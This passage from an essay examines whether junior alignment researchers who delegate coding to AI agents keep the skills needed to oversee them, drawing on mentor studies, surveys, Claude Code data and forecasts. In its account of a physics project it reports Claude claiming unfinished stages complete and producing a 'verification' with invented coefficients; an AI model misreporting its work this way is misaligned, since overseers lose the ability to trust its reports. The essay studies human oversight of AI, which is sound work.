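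They first read the program's private mailing list for mentors from November 2022 to March 2026 and analyzed 15 relevant discussions with 194 replies. In June and July 2026 they interviewed 15 mentors and administrators, chosen from 132 volunteers to vary in experience, size of organization and opinion of AI. Five of the 15 felt positive about AI tools in open-source development, four felt negative and six were neutral. Two researchers coded the material independently and resolved disagreements in weekly meetings.

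The main finding is that a newcomer's work has become weaker evidence of what the newcomer understands.

| Evidence mentors used | How AI weakened it | What some mentors did or proposed instead |
|---|---|---|
| Small starter tasks | Applicants could complete them without understanding them | Tasks that require knowledge of the particular project |
| Written proposals | One applicant with a correct-looking proposal could not use basic programming tools | Coding live on a shared screen, or a record of earlier contributions |
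| Answers to questions about the code | Some newcomers replied with AI-generated text | Follow-up questions about their reasoning and how they checked the work |

Mentors also worried that newcomers were skipping the debugging that would have developed their judgment. One recalled that debugging together had helped both mentor and newcomer grow. Another mentored a newcomer who could not submit more work until their AI usage limit was renewed. Other mentors saw benefits, such as newcomers asking more nuanced questions and getting immediate feedback. One used AI to prepare introductory material and answer questions faster.

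Checking newcomers' code left mentors less time to teach. One mentor described newcomers submitting 5,000-line contributions and expecting reviews within two days. Another estimated that reviewing code took 20 to 30 percent longer when a newcomer had disclosed using AI. One organization left the program because it couldn't handle the workload. Its mentor had banned AI and said it was nearly impossible to prove who had written a piece of code, so enforcing the ban may have added to the burden.

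Xing and colleagues conclude that rules requiring newcomers to understand their code work better than rules about whether AI wrote it. A mentor who asks newcomers to explain their choices can check their understanding and teach them in the same conversation, instead of having to investigate who wrote the code. This argument is sensible, but the researchers did not measure whether newcomers learned more under either kind of rule.

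The researchers also did not interview any newcomers. The study is good evidence that these mentors spend more effort on checking and trust finished work less. Its only evidence about learning is what the mentors inferred, and they complain that they can no longer infer much from a newcomer's work. Some newcomers may be learning in ways their mentors don't see, and others may have learned little even before AI. The researchers acknowledge that the mailing list may also overrepresent bad experiences.

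Open-source mentors read code because other people will have to maintain it, and that code now gives them less evidence than it used to. Many alignment mentors never read their fellows' code, so they had less of this evidence to lose.

One open-source mentor responds to code that looks AI-generated by asking, "How did you check it?" An alignment mentor could ask the same about a dataset. If Kane had answered that a second agent had reviewed the data blind, the answer would have sounded excellent. To learn that the review wasn't blind, the mentor would have had to ask to see the question the second agent received, which included the file name.

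## Whether supervising AI needs the skills handed to it

The last step of the argument about delegation is that overseeing AI will require the judgment juniors miss out on. Whether this holds depends on what people need to know to catch an AI's mistakes. A mentor could spot the flaw in Kane's blind review without being able to write its code, but only by knowing how blind reviews work. If catching mistakes mostly requires knowledge of experiments, people might get it without writing much code. The argument also depends on how much longer people will have to catch these mistakes.

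### What Anthropic's staff reported

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 about how Claude had changed their work, and interviewed 53 of them at length. On average, they reported using Claude in 59 percent of their work, and 55 percent used it for debugging every day. Yet more than half said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work. They directed Claude through the rest and checked its output.

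Anthropic's "paradox of supervision" comes from this research. One respondent worried less about losing the ability to code than about losing the ability to use AI safely. A security engineer recalled Claude proposing something "really smart in the dangerous way", as a talented junior engineer might. Anthropic thinks only users with judgment and experience could have recognized the problem.

Respondents also said that debugging used to teach them how a system works, because tracking down a difficult bug meant reading a lot of documentation and code that turned out to be irrelevant to it. One person said this happens much less now because Claude goes straight to the problem. Another used to explore every setting of a new tool but now asks AI how to use it, and so never becomes an expert in it.

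Others saw little harm. Some said they learned faster because they could test ideas quickly. One was certain of losing software engineering skills but expected to regain them if needed. Another rejected the phrase "getting rusty" because it implies that coding will return to what it was. The senior engineer who was sad that juniors asked fewer questions also thought they now got better answers and learned faster.

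Employees may have exaggerated Claude's benefits because Anthropic sells Claude and their answers were not anonymous, but they had less reason to exaggerate their worries. The researchers contacted 207 people directly, of whom 64 responded, and the other respondents came from a post on an internal channel, so people with strong opinions may be overrepresented. Nobody tested whether any of the respondents had become worse at supervising Claude.

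Most of these people had probably learned to program before coding agents existed, so they were mainly describing the loss of skills they already had. One senior engineer, who knew what a good answer looked like from having learned software engineering "the hard way", thought someone earlier in their career would need a lot of deliberate effort to keep improving. This was a guess about juniors from someone senior, much like Bainbridge's worry about later generations of plant operators.

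### How Schwartz caught Claude's errors

Matthew Schwartz's physics project shows more precisely what an expert supervisor contributes. In *Vibe physics*, a March 2026 post on Anthropic's website, Schwartz describes Claude's errors and what he did about them. He chose a calculation of the kind he would give a second-year graduate student, and he was confident that he could do it himself. The task was to correct a prediction about the debris from particle collisions where the usual approximations break down. He gave Claude only written instructions and edited no files. Claude's first draft was 20 pages long.

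| What Claude did | Knowledge that would expose it |
|---|---|
| Announced that it had finished a stage after 7 of its 14 tasks | The number of tasks in the plan |
| Put formulas in the draft that differed from its own notes | None, if someone compares the two |
| Left one kind of uncertainty out of a plot and smoothed the curve | Which uncertainties the plot should include |
| Took the paper's central formula from a different physical system | Why the formula does not apply to this one |
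| Produced a "verification" that used invented coefficients | What the paper's equations contain |
| Missed terms that GPT and Gemini also missed | How physicists remove infinite quantities from such calculations |

Anyone patient could have caught the skipped tasks and the mismatched formulas. The wrong central formula was much harder to catch. Schwartz missed it at first because it looked natural, then needed hours to confirm that it was the problem. Claude fixed it after he pointed out which part was wrong and told Claude to derive it again from first principles.

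Claude also didn't know which checks to run. Physicists have standard ones for this kind of calculation, such as testing whether a result agrees with a simpler calculation where both should hold. When Schwartz named a check, Claude did it in about fiveminutes, but he thought a student who didn't know how might take two weeks. Much of his supervision was knowing what to ask for and refusing to accept "verified" as an answer.

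He didn't need to write code to catch any of these errors. But in theoretical physics, the closest equivalent to implementing an experiment is doing the calculation, and he had done calculations for decades. His knowledge of the subject let him catch errors that Claude, GPT and Gemini had missed, but the project doesn't show whether someone could gain that knowledge by supervising calculations from the start.

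*The machines are fine. I'm worried about us* uses Schwartz's project with Claude to argue that researchers can't supervise AI without the skills they hand to it. Karamanis writes that if Bob had been the supervisor, the paper would have been wrong and neither Bob nor Claude would have known. That is probably true of Bob after one year. Karamanis also infers that Schwartz caught the errors because of his years of hand calculation. Schwartz says only that one suspicious logarithmic term "seemed off", but the inference is plausible because he calls expertise essential and says long experience produces scientific taste.

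The essay is also wrong to say that Schwartz fails to mention how much beginners learn from tedious work. He calls such work one of the main ways graduate students learn, and adds that he is relieved to delegate it. He admits he has no great answer for what students should do now. He advises them to get to know the models well and to consider experimental science, where people still have to take measurements and adjust equipment by hand.

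Bob's paper in the essay is correct, although Bob could not have checked it. Schwartz's project was also meant for a beginner, but Claude's draft was badly wrong. If agents get most beginners' projects right, a fellow like Bob can finish several without anyone learning whether they can oversee an agent. The weakness would appear only on a harder project, or on one the agent happened to get wrong.

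Astronomers have had similar experiences. In *The Last Astronomers*, Sokol (2026) reports that Cecilia Garraffo of the Center for Astrophysics in Massachusetts asked Claude and ChatGPT to find an exact description of a rotating black hole in an alternative theory of gravity. Claude produced an impressive-looking paper, but Garraffo, who had worked on such theories with pen and paper early in her career, realized when she read it that it only restated existing ideas in a complicated way. Her colleague Rafael Martínez-Galarza told Sokol that learning to code and supervise students before AI arrived had put him in a "sweet spot", where he could benefit from the tools without trusting them blindly.

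### Knowledge of the subject and knowledge of code

A much larger data set separates the two kinds of knowledge, though imperfectly. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzes about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by roughly 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI model read each transcript and rated the user's expertise at that task. An accountant who had never used Python would count as an expert if they told Claude exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce and noticed the case it got wrong. An experienced engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language would count as a beginner.

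The model also assessed whether users had achieved their goals. It counted a success as "verified" only if it found hard evidence, such as passing tests or saved changes to the code.

| Users | Verified success | At least partial success |
|---|---|---|
| Novices at the task | 15% | 77% |
| Intermediate to expert at the task | 28–33% | 91–92% |
| In software occupations (sessions that produced code) | 34% | 89% |
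| In other occupations (sessions that produced code) | 29% | 88% |

The expertise figures compare sessions with the same kind of work, subject, month, estimated value and broad type of occupation. After errors or failed tests, novices gave up without writing any code in 19 percent of sessions, compared with 5 to 7 percent for everyone else.

Anthropic concludes that a coding background is becoming less relevant to successful programming, but that understanding the problem still matters. Most of the benefit comes from a working grasp of the subject, and deep mastery adds little. If the same is true of alignment research, a junior researcher who becomes reasonably good at designing experiments could direct agents well without years of programming. Juniors would then be handing AI a different skill from the one they need to supervise it.

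The evidence for this is weaker than you might expect from the number of sessions. When the task is a piece of software, knowing the code counts as expertise, and one of Anthropic's examples of an expert is a user who knows the codebase deeply. Occupation is also a poor measure of coding ability, since many scientists have programmed for years. And the ratings of expertise and success come from the same transcript, so someone who says precisely what they want and then confirms that they got it will seem both more expert and more successful. Anthropic suspects something like this happened with managers, who had the highest rate of verified success.

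A bigger problem is that a session can count as a success even when its result is wrong. In the flattery experiment, the script runs, the agent saves its code and the fellow is pleased with the chart, so the session would probably count as a success. Anthropic could not see whether anyone later found a fault or threw the code away. Novices are less likely to notice such faults, so they may be further behind than they appear in the table.

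The researchers also divided the decisions in each session into planning (what to do) and execution (how to do it). Users made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, and Claude made about 80 percent of the execution decisions. That division seems sensible for a bookkeeping script. In the flattery experiment, the fellow plans to measure how often the model agrees with mistakes, and the agent decides how the script recognizes agreement, which looks like a coding detail but could determine the whole result. Subject knowledge helps only if the fellow realizes the agent has made this decision and asks to see it.

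People who direct agents also seem to spend less time debugging. The share of sessions devoted to fixing broken code fell from 33 to 19 percent in seven months. Part of the change may come from new users with different tasks, but junior researchers who hope to learn by watching an agent fix code will probably have fewer chances to do so.

### Juniors directing agents, with seniors looking on

Feng, Yun and Wang (2026), in *From Junior to Senior*, studied 20 professional software engineers. Five seniors first described tasks that depend on knowledge they found hard to put into words. The researchers turned one of these tasks into a web application with three bugs that made it hang without any error message. Ten juniors with at most a year of full-time experience then had 30 minutes to repair it using Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI. Five other seniors reviewed the juniors' code, written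 explanations and all their prompts to the AI.

Five juniors fixed all three bugs, three fixed two, one fixed only one, and one fixed none. A junior who already knew React, which the application was built with, finished in 15 minutes and said they knew where to look and what to ask. Another stopped after seven minutes with one bug unfixed. The junior who fixed none didn't know the programming language well, hesitated to let the agent edit the code, and mostly asked about concepts. People who used AI this way did well on the Trio quiz, but here the approach left too little time to fix the bugs.

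Some juniors caught the agent's mistakes. One stopped it when its edits began to spread too widely, and the fix needed only three lines. Another refused a broad deletion meant to fix a narrow bug. But a third junior wrongly objected when the agent disabled part of the application. These engineers clearly had some judgment after a year or less at work, but it wasn't always reliable.

Most finished without understanding the code well. On a five-point scale, half rated their understanding at 2, and nobody rated it at 5. Their average confidence in coding without AI fell from 3.9 before the task to 3.3 after it. Four became more confident in judging AI's work, three became less confident, and three did not change.

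The seniors wanted juniors to understand the problem before asking for changes, and to use ordinary tools such as logs and debuggers alongside the agent. One said a junior who kept prompting without reading the replies was in a "prompting spiral". Another complained that junior colleagues now report that something is broken without suggesting why. The same senior credited their intuition partly to reading a lot of code, including other people's. Juniors can still read code when an agent writes it. Other seniors credited their intuition to mistakes that had real consequences, such as taking down a live database.

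Feng and colleagues conclude that seniors steer AI with instincts they formed before it existed. Their evidence is mostly seniors' accounts of their own careers. No senior attempted the repair, and the researchers showed the reviewers where the bugs were before showing them the juniors' work, which made it easier to see what a junior should have asked. One senior suspected that some experienced engineers direct language models worse than juniors who have always used them. A better test would give seniors and juniors the same agent and the same hidden bugs.

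### The comparison with assembly language

Early programmers wrote assembly language, which spells out nearly every instruction to the processor. Most programmers now write in more readable languages, which a program called a compiler translates. Few of them could check its output, and their software works anyway. Some Anthropic employees think English is becoming the next programming language, and one of the seniors Feng and colleagues interviewed made a similar prediction. On this view, worrying about fellows who can't write a training script is like worrying about programmers who never learned assembly.

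The comparison is imperfect because a compiler receives a program that already specifies exactly what should happen, and produces instructions that do the same thing, with very rare exceptions. A request in English to score whether a model agrees with a mistake leaves open what counts as agreement. A fellow who gives up coding therefore hands over decisions that programmers kept when they gave up assembly. Programmers also had decades to learn that they could trust compilers, whereas Claude told Schwartz that it had verified things it hadn't.

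One Anthropic employee noted that most programmers lost a deep understanding of how computers handle memory when they moved to higher-level languages. This loss seldom hurts them, because the languages manage memory reliably and specialists still look after the details.

Some parts of an alignment experiment resemble compiled code. If an agent fails to rent a processor or open a file, the fellow will usually find out, so fellows can probably give up such work with little loss. They have more reason to set the scoring rules, choose the comparison and decide which data to exclude themselves, because a bad choice can still produce a convincing chart.

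If the comparison with compilers is right, juniors should spend their time learning to say exactly what an experiment must measure, and a few specialists can keep the ability to inspect the code. If it is wrong, juniors will be like programmers who have an unreliable compiler and cannot read its output. Agents could also become very good at following exact instructions. Juniors would then need little coding, but they would still have to know how experiments go wrong to write those instructions.

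### When other AIs do the checking

Some developers already cope with the demands of supervising AI agents by passing part of the work to other agents. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) report this in *The Work Behind Delegation*, based on discussions on Reddit. They studied those discussions using a framework they had developed by watching 19 developers direct agents on their own projects and asking them to draw how they supervised the work. They did not measure how many errors the supervising agents caught. They also required the 19 developers to have at least three years of experience, so that they could judge an agent's output critically. A beginner who sets up the same arrangement has less experience to draw on when the agents are wrong.

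Schwartz's project gives some idea of how well AI checkers work. He had Claude write out its calculations in detail and gave them to GPT and Gemini. GPT and Claude caught each other's errors, and GPT solved the hardest integral. He took agreement among all three as a good sign. But when he checked the work himself, he found a few places where all three had missed terms.

Adding AI checkers helps less when models make the same mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each checker misses 30 percent of faults. If their misses are unrelated, adding more checkers soon catches nearly every fault. In the last column below, each checker still misses 30 percent of faults, but every model misses the same one fault in ten.

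| Number of checkers | Faults that all miss, if misses are unrelated | Faults that all miss, if one in ten fools every model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 14% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 11% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 10% |

A second model might well notice the fault in the flattery experiment's scoring script, since scripts often go wrong in this way. The fellow would then avoid a false result without needing taste. But models with similar training might also share a mistake, such as accepting the same poor definition of flattery, and their agreement would make the fellow more confident.

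Someone also has to find out how good the checkers are. One method is to hide known faults in experiments and count how many the checkers find, but whoever hides the faults must know how experiments fail, and will tend to choose faults they can already imagine. Alignment research is also partly meant to establish whether people can trust AI systems, and an AI's approval alone can't settle that question.

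If AI checkers become reliable, the field could manage with a few people who can test them, and most juniors could delegate without endangering oversight. If they don't, people will have to find the faults that AI checkers miss. That would take better judgment than catching today's errors, and the people doing it would have had less practice.

### The chance that the skill expires first

Some researchers expect AI to outgrow human supervision before today's juniors become experienced. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks progress by a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the longest horizon of a public model at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with answers that can be checked. The longest horizon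 was about an hour in March 2025, and horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

At that pace, time horizons grow about a hundredfold in two years, which is roughly how long someone stays a junior researcher. The 27 hours would become about 2,700, more than a year of full-time work. A fellow who starts today would then be supervising projects as long as Schwartz's used to be, but agents would finish them in far less time.

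The exact horizons are uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data to account for variation in people's completion times and for failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. But an error as large as the differences between individual people would move the horizons up or down by a factor of 2.3. If the same applied to the 27-hour figure, the true value could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. Because horizons double so quickly, an error of that size would shift the dates by only about four months.

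For juniors, it matters more whether horizons measure the right ability. METR also gave models tasks that call for judgment, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarizes MIT Technology Review's account of the results. Models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The flattery experiment is an evaluation, so designing a good version of it is close to what the models failed to do. These results are consistent with *TasteVal*, where a model chose experiments better than the experts did, but on tasks where a script could score every attempt.

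If this gap lasts, coding and choosing experiments on problems with clear scores will be the first skills people stop needing. People would still have to judge whether an experiment measures anything worth knowing. But counting on the gap to last for years would be risky, given how fast models have caught up elsewhere.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, predicts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. It also gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. One of its methods extends the recent trend in AI's research taste and gives a date of July or September 2027. Another extends employees' estimates of how much AI speeds up their work and gives mid-2028.

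These forecasts rely heavily on one piece of evidence that outsiders cannot examine. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and that perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration came from AI. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Lifland and colleagues also say that less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their own model gave such acceleration a chance of under 4 percent.

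Even if the forecast is right, human judgment might not become useless in 2027. Lifland and colleagues call AI researchers superhuman if a company would rather keep only them than have the world's best human researchers with no AI. This definition leaves open whether people working with AI could still add something, such as noticing that its research rests on a bad measure. The forecasters also say companies are not on track to align such a system, and they call for a pause. If they are right about both the date and the danger, competent oversight matters most in the months before the system arrives, and the people available to provide it will mostly be those who already have the skill.

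In that case, a junior entering the field now would have little time to benefit from slow training, and might do more good by using agents to contribute right away. If the forecast is wrong, or developers do slow down, the field will need experienced overseers for years, and many of them will come from today's juniors.

Whether a junior should skip practice depends on how likely it is that AI will soon take over research, and a rough calculation gives the threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one month of coding by hand makes each later month of research 10 percent more valuable for as long as human judgment matters. If it matters for only eight months afterward, the junior gains 0.8 of a month's work, for a net loss of 0.2. If it matters for 60 months, the junior gains six months' work, for a net gain of five. Work done shortly before AI takes over may be especially important,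 so suppose each month counts five times as much in the short case. The net loss there becomes one month, so practice is worthwhile unless the junior is more than 83 percent sure of the short case.

If practice makes later work only 5 percent more valuable, the loss in the short case grows to three months and the gain in the long case shrinks to two months. Practice is then worthwhile only for someone who gives the short case less than a 40 percent chance. A junior who gives it a 60 percent chance should code by hand for a month if the benefit is 10 percent, but not if it is 5 percent. Nobody has measured that benefit for alignment research.

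## Training arrangements that keep hands-on practice

Education research on when beginners should work things out for themselves doesn't support making every fellow write all their own code, which is the simplest remedy for lost practice.

### Worked examples and productive failure

A worked example is a problem shown with its full step-by-step solution. The educational psychologist John Sweller argued that beginners learn well from worked examples because people can keep only a few new things in mind at once. A beginner busy searching for a solution has little attention left for learning the method. *A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* (Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues, 2023) combined 55 studies and found that worked examples raised performance by 0.48 standard deviations on average. With an effect of that size, a typical student who studied examples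 would outscore about 68 percent of the comparison group.

Manu Kapur, who studies learning at ETH Zurich, favors "productive failure", in which students attempt a problem they don't yet know how to solve before a teacher explains the solution. *When Problem Solving Followed by Instruction Works* (Sinha and Kapur, 2021) combined 53 studies that compared trying first with being taught first. Students who tried first did 0.36 standard deviations better (95 percent interval 0.20 to 0.51). Being taught first worked better for children in second to fifth grade and for general skills not tied to one subject. Correcting for unpublished studies raised the estimate to 0.87, but such corrections usually lower an estimate, so the smaller figure seems safer.

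An ETH course offered students problems to try before five key lectures each semester. About 60 percent took part, and their pass rate was higher than the 55 percent of earlier years, according to *Those who fail productively are all the wiser* (2021). Taking part was voluntary, so the participants may have been keener students who would have passed more often anyway.

Part of the disagreement may come from differences in the material being taught. Chen and Kalyuga (2020), in *Exploring factors influencing the effectiveness of explicit instruction first and problem-solving first*, point to "element interactivity", meaning how many parts of a task a learner must consider together. A fellow's first training script has many such parts, since the data format, the model, the settings and the processor's memory all affect one another, which is a good reason to study a working script first. Choosing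 between two comparisons involves fewer parts, so a fellow could try it before hearing the mentor's answer.

A beginner would do better to spend an hour reading a small experiment that the mentor trusts, then write a similar one with help available, than to start with an empty file and a ban on AI. Neither Sweller's theory nor Kapur's supports the second approach. Sweller would object that the beginner has no example to study, and Kapur would object that nobody teaches the solution afterwards.

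Beginners should need less of this support as they learn. Learning & the Brain's *One Size Doesn’t Fit All* summarizes a meta-analysis of 60 studies by Tetzlaff and colleagues, in which people with little prior knowledge learned more with a lot of support (d = 0.505) and people who knew more did better with less (d = -0.428). But most research on worked examples uses problems with clear answers. In *The worked example and expertise reversal effect in less structured tasks* (2013), Nievelstein, van Gog and colleagues taught law students to reason about cases, which is closer to alignment research. Both beginners and advanced students learned more from worked examples than from solving problems. If the same is true of alignment research, a mentor's annotated account of how a strange result turned out to be a bug could stay useful well after a fellow's first month.

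Some evidence suggests that running and fixing code helps learners more than hints alone. *AI Cosmos* (2026) describes a randomized trial with 54 learners. One group used an ordinary AI assistant, a second had an AI teacher that withheld complete solutions, and a third worked under the same restriction but also had a workbench for writing, running and debugging code. The third group improved most, among both stronger and weaker learners. The trial tested the paper's own system and had only 7 to 11 people per group at each skill level, so the result needs repeating. Still, it suggests a way to improve on the guided mathematics tutor, which prevented harm but produced no gain.

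### Doing the first one by hand

A fellow can combine examples with practice by doing the first task of each kind personally and giving later ones to an agent. Doing the first one teaches the fellow what can go wrong and produces a result to compare with the agent's. This takes hours, but only once for each kind of task.

Some junior developers already follow a similar rule. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (Bastos and Ribeiro, 2026) reports interviews with 13 interns and junior developers in Brazil about when they let themselves use AI. They usually decided based on whether they could check the result, rather than on the deadline or the task's complexity. One said, "I only use AI for things I already know how to do". They generally gave AI page layouts, simple database operations and automated tests, and kept architectural decisions and client-specific business rules for themselves.

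Two exceptions show why the developers were careful. One who didn't know the subject had AI connect an application to Google Maps, and still felt uneasy after a colleague had reviewed the code. Another, working on a financial project, let AI implement a rule without understanding it. The client noticed the mistake, and the team had to reverse operations.

The interviewees described four habits that protected their learning:

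- reviewing all output before accepting it
- refusing to use code they didn't understand
- asking the AI to explain or defend its suggestions
- practising separately without AI

An intern with four months' experience reported the same protective habits as a developer with a year's, so Bastos and Ribeiro conclude that companies can teach these habits from the start. That seems reasonable, but they recorded only what people said they did. Several said that AI let them finish work in languages they hadn't mastered, which fits poorly with using it only where they could check the result. Nearly everyone thought AI made people dependent but denied that it had happened to them. A fellow's belief that they use AI carefully is therefore weak evidence that they do.

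The rule also has a gap, because the developers often gave debugging to AI, and debugging may be how people learn to check anything. An alignment fellow may also feel able to check a scoring script because it runs and returns sensible numbers. To follow the rule, the fellow should say in advance what a wrong result would look like.

In *Managing AI dependency* (Harlan, Ly and Tsai, 2026), students at the University of California, Berkeley, described setting similar limits on their AI use. Some tried problems alone before asking AI, and others alternated between working with and without it. Some refused to pay for AI subscriptions because they thought better models would tempt them to overuse AI. The study did not measure whether these limits improved learning.

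Fellows working by hand also need a rule for what to do when they get stuck. Kurniawan, Chandra and colleagues (2025), in *Designing for Novice Debuggers*, tested an assistant that offers hints and quizzes. They asked students not to look at the full solution unless they were still stuck after 15 minutes. They cite earlier research showing that novices can usually fix a bug once they have found it, so finding it is the hard part. Yet the ten students' favorite features included one that highlighted the lines likely to contain the error. A fellow who wants to practice finding bugs could instead ask the assistant which values to print, and use them to work out where the code goes wrong.

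### Asking for explanations and giving them

Asking an agent to explain its code takes a minute, but the evidence that this helps is mixed. People who sought explanations did well in the Trio trial and in Sankaranarayanan's experiment with React. In Balepur and colleagues' web-game experiment, however, the six agent users who asked for an explanation of the codebase answered 64 percent of comprehension questions correctly. That was the lowest figure for any of the four prompting strategies, although these users had slightly more background knowledge than the others. Perhaps this is because a general explanation is easy to skim, whereas users have to read the code to ask about a puzzling line in it.

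Reading the code was associated with better understanding. Seven users who accepted the agent's changes one file at a time averaged 78 percent, compared with 62 percent for six who accepted them by sending another prompt. The first group also knew more to begin with, so reading the code explains at most part of the gap. They still averaged less than the people who had written their own code.

Requiring people to explain AI-written code has stronger support. In Sankaranarayanan's study, participants who had to do this repaired a later fault almost as often as those who had coded by hand. They needed 2.4 attempts on average to give an acceptable explanation, and most rejected answers repeated the prompt or variable names. Most participants found the requirement annoying at first, but one said it "forced me to read the code".

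This seems to conflict with the mathematics studies, where Barbieri and colleagues found that worked examples helped less when students also had to explain them. One possible reason is that the mathematics students had little to do except study the example, so the prompts mainly added work. Without prompts, the programmers could have added the code without reading it. If so, fellows should explain code that they would be tempted to skip, but can study a good example without explaining it.

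The explanations took a median of 14 minutes, and the whole programming task took 65 minutes instead of 48. A fellow who explained everything an agent wrote at that rate would lose much of the time the agent saved. It makes more sense to explain only the parts that could reverse a conclusion, such as the scoring rule.

The listener could be another AI model, as in the experiment, but a mentor can also ask why the fellow measured something at all. In 12 of Bastos and Ribeiro's 13 interviews, juniors no longer brought seniors basic questions about implementation. Seniors therefore lose a way to notice what a junior doesn't know, and Bastos and Ribeiro advise mentors to ask about the basics themselves. A mentor could choose one function each week and ask how the chart would change if that function were wrong. This might take ten minutes of their weekly hour.

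### Predictions, a log and raw data

Before running an experiment, the fellow can write down the number they expect and why. This takes two minutes and makes it harder to believe afterwards that they expected whatever result they got. It also helps them spot suspicious results, including those far better than predicted, which deserve as much checking as those far worse.

Neel Nanda recommends the same exercise with mentors. Before asking whether to run experiment A or B, the fellow predicts the mentor's answer and reasoning. If the prediction is wrong, the fellow asks what the mentor knew or noticed, then paraphrases the argument and asks what is missing. A fellow who asks three questions a week makes 36 predictions in a 12-week program. Fellows can also guess a paper's methods and results before reading them. Nanda bases these recommendations on his own experience.

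To make the predictions useful later, the fellow should keep a log that records the alternatives, the prediction, the outcome and the cause of any mistake for each decision. An agent can record every command it ran, but the fellow has to supply the reasons for choosing the experiment. Ten minutes a day is probably enough, with time each week to look for repeated errors. If the same mistake appears three times, the fellow can add a check for it that runs before every experiment. Kane regrets not keeping such a log, which is a reason to try one, though it doesn't show how much a log would have helped.

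The time and benefit of reading raw data are easier to estimate. If a fault affects a share *f* of the replies and the fellow reads *n* of them at random, the chance of reading at least one faulty reply is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. Reading 50 replies takes about 25 minutes and gives a 99 percent chance of including a fault that affects one reply in ten, or a 64 percent chance for a fault that affects one in fifty. The fellow may still miss a fault in a reply they read, so it helps to score the replies before looking at the agent's scores, then reread those where the scores disagree.

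### Olah's exercises for choosing problems

Working by hand does little to improve how researchers choose problems, the part of research taste that is slowest to develop. *Research Taste Exercises* describes five ways to get more feedback on these choices.

1. List research ideas, have a respected mentor rate each from 1 to 10, and discuss the disagreements that remain after some thought.
2. When other people try an idea you also had, compare their results with what you expected.
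3. Interview researchers about why they work on their problems and how they choose them.
4. Read the history of science, and ask why some researchers pursued important directions that others ignored.
5. Ask where your own taste and your community's have gone wrong, and state the best case for a neighboring group's view.

The first exercise fits easily into a fellowship. A fellow might spend an hour writing ten ideas and privately rating them, and the mentor might spend 20 minutes rating the same ideas. Interviews take perhaps half an hour each. The second exercise requires almost no work but can take months to produce an answer, and the fourth takes as long as reading a book. Olah reports only that such exercises seemed to help him and the occasional person he mentored. None of the exercises involves code, so a fellow who saves time by delegating coding to AI could spend some of it on them.

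### A twelve-week project on detecting flattery

Suppose a fellow has 12 weeks to find out whether a simple classifier can detect flattery from a language model's activations, the lists of numbers the model computes at each layer as it processes text. The classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and turns the total into a probability that the reply is flattering. Training adjusts the weights until the probabilities fit a set of labeled replies. The fellow then tests the classifier on replies it was not trained on.

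The fellow can program a little but has never trained a classifier. Agents install software and rent processors from the first day, so the table covers only tasks in which a mistake could change the conclusion without being noticed. The hours are illustrative.

| Task | What the fellow does first by hand | Hours | When it passes to an agent | Check that permits it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label replies | Writes a definition of flattery and labels 100 replies | 8 | Week 2 | On 100 new replies, half of them flattering, the agent agrees with the fellow's hidden labels at least 90 times |
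| Save activations | Writes a script for one layer of a small model | 10 | Week 3 | The agent's script, written without seeing the fellow's, gives the same numbers for 20 replies |
| Train the classifier | Trains and tests it on one layer | 8 | Week 4 | Accuracy matches the fellow's, and no user question appears in both the training and test data |
| Draw charts | Plots the first result | 2 | Week 4 | The fellow can recalculate one point from the raw file |
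| Look for shortcuts | Tests whether a reply's length alone predicts its label | 8 | Week 6 | The agent finds a different shortcut that the fellow has hidden in the data |
| Test new topics | Tries the classifier on one new topic and reads its errors | 8 | Week 8 | The fellow predicts accuracy on the next topic in writing and can explain 20 of the errors to the mentor |
| Repeat the main result | Rewrites the central experiment from its description | 16 | Never | None; the fellow does this in week 11 |

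Half the replies in the first check must be flattering. Otherwise, an agent that never used the label "flattering" could score well. In the second check, the agent must not see the fellow's script because it might copy a mistake, such as reading the activations before the model has finished its reply. Even then, two matching scripts could still share an error.

Suppose that in week 4 the fellow predicts 80 percent accuracy and gets 97 percent. The gap leads the fellow to read 50 replies and notice that the flattering ones are much longer. Without a written prediction, 97 percent might simply have looked like success. A classifier given only the word count scores 93 percent. After the fellow matches the lengths of the two kinds of reply, the classifier that uses activations scores 76 percent, which is more believable. An agent could have run the length test in minutes, but the fellow had to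 think to ask for it. By week 6, the fellow knows to ask about length, topic and punctuation, and can let the agent run the tests.

The hand work takes 60 hours, an eighth of a 480-hour program. Predictions and a log take another 10 hours, reading raw replies 5, explaining important code 6, and two tests of progress 10, for a total of 91 hours, or 19 percent of the program. A fellow who could have finished 25 delegated experiments might finish 20 instead, and would have to learn about a quarter more from each to make up the difference, not counting what the hand work teaches. A fellow who can already pass the check for a task in the first week should delegate that task at once. Scheduling the remaining practice helps, since surgical residents who had to arrange their own mostly didn't get enough.

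### A test with planted flaws

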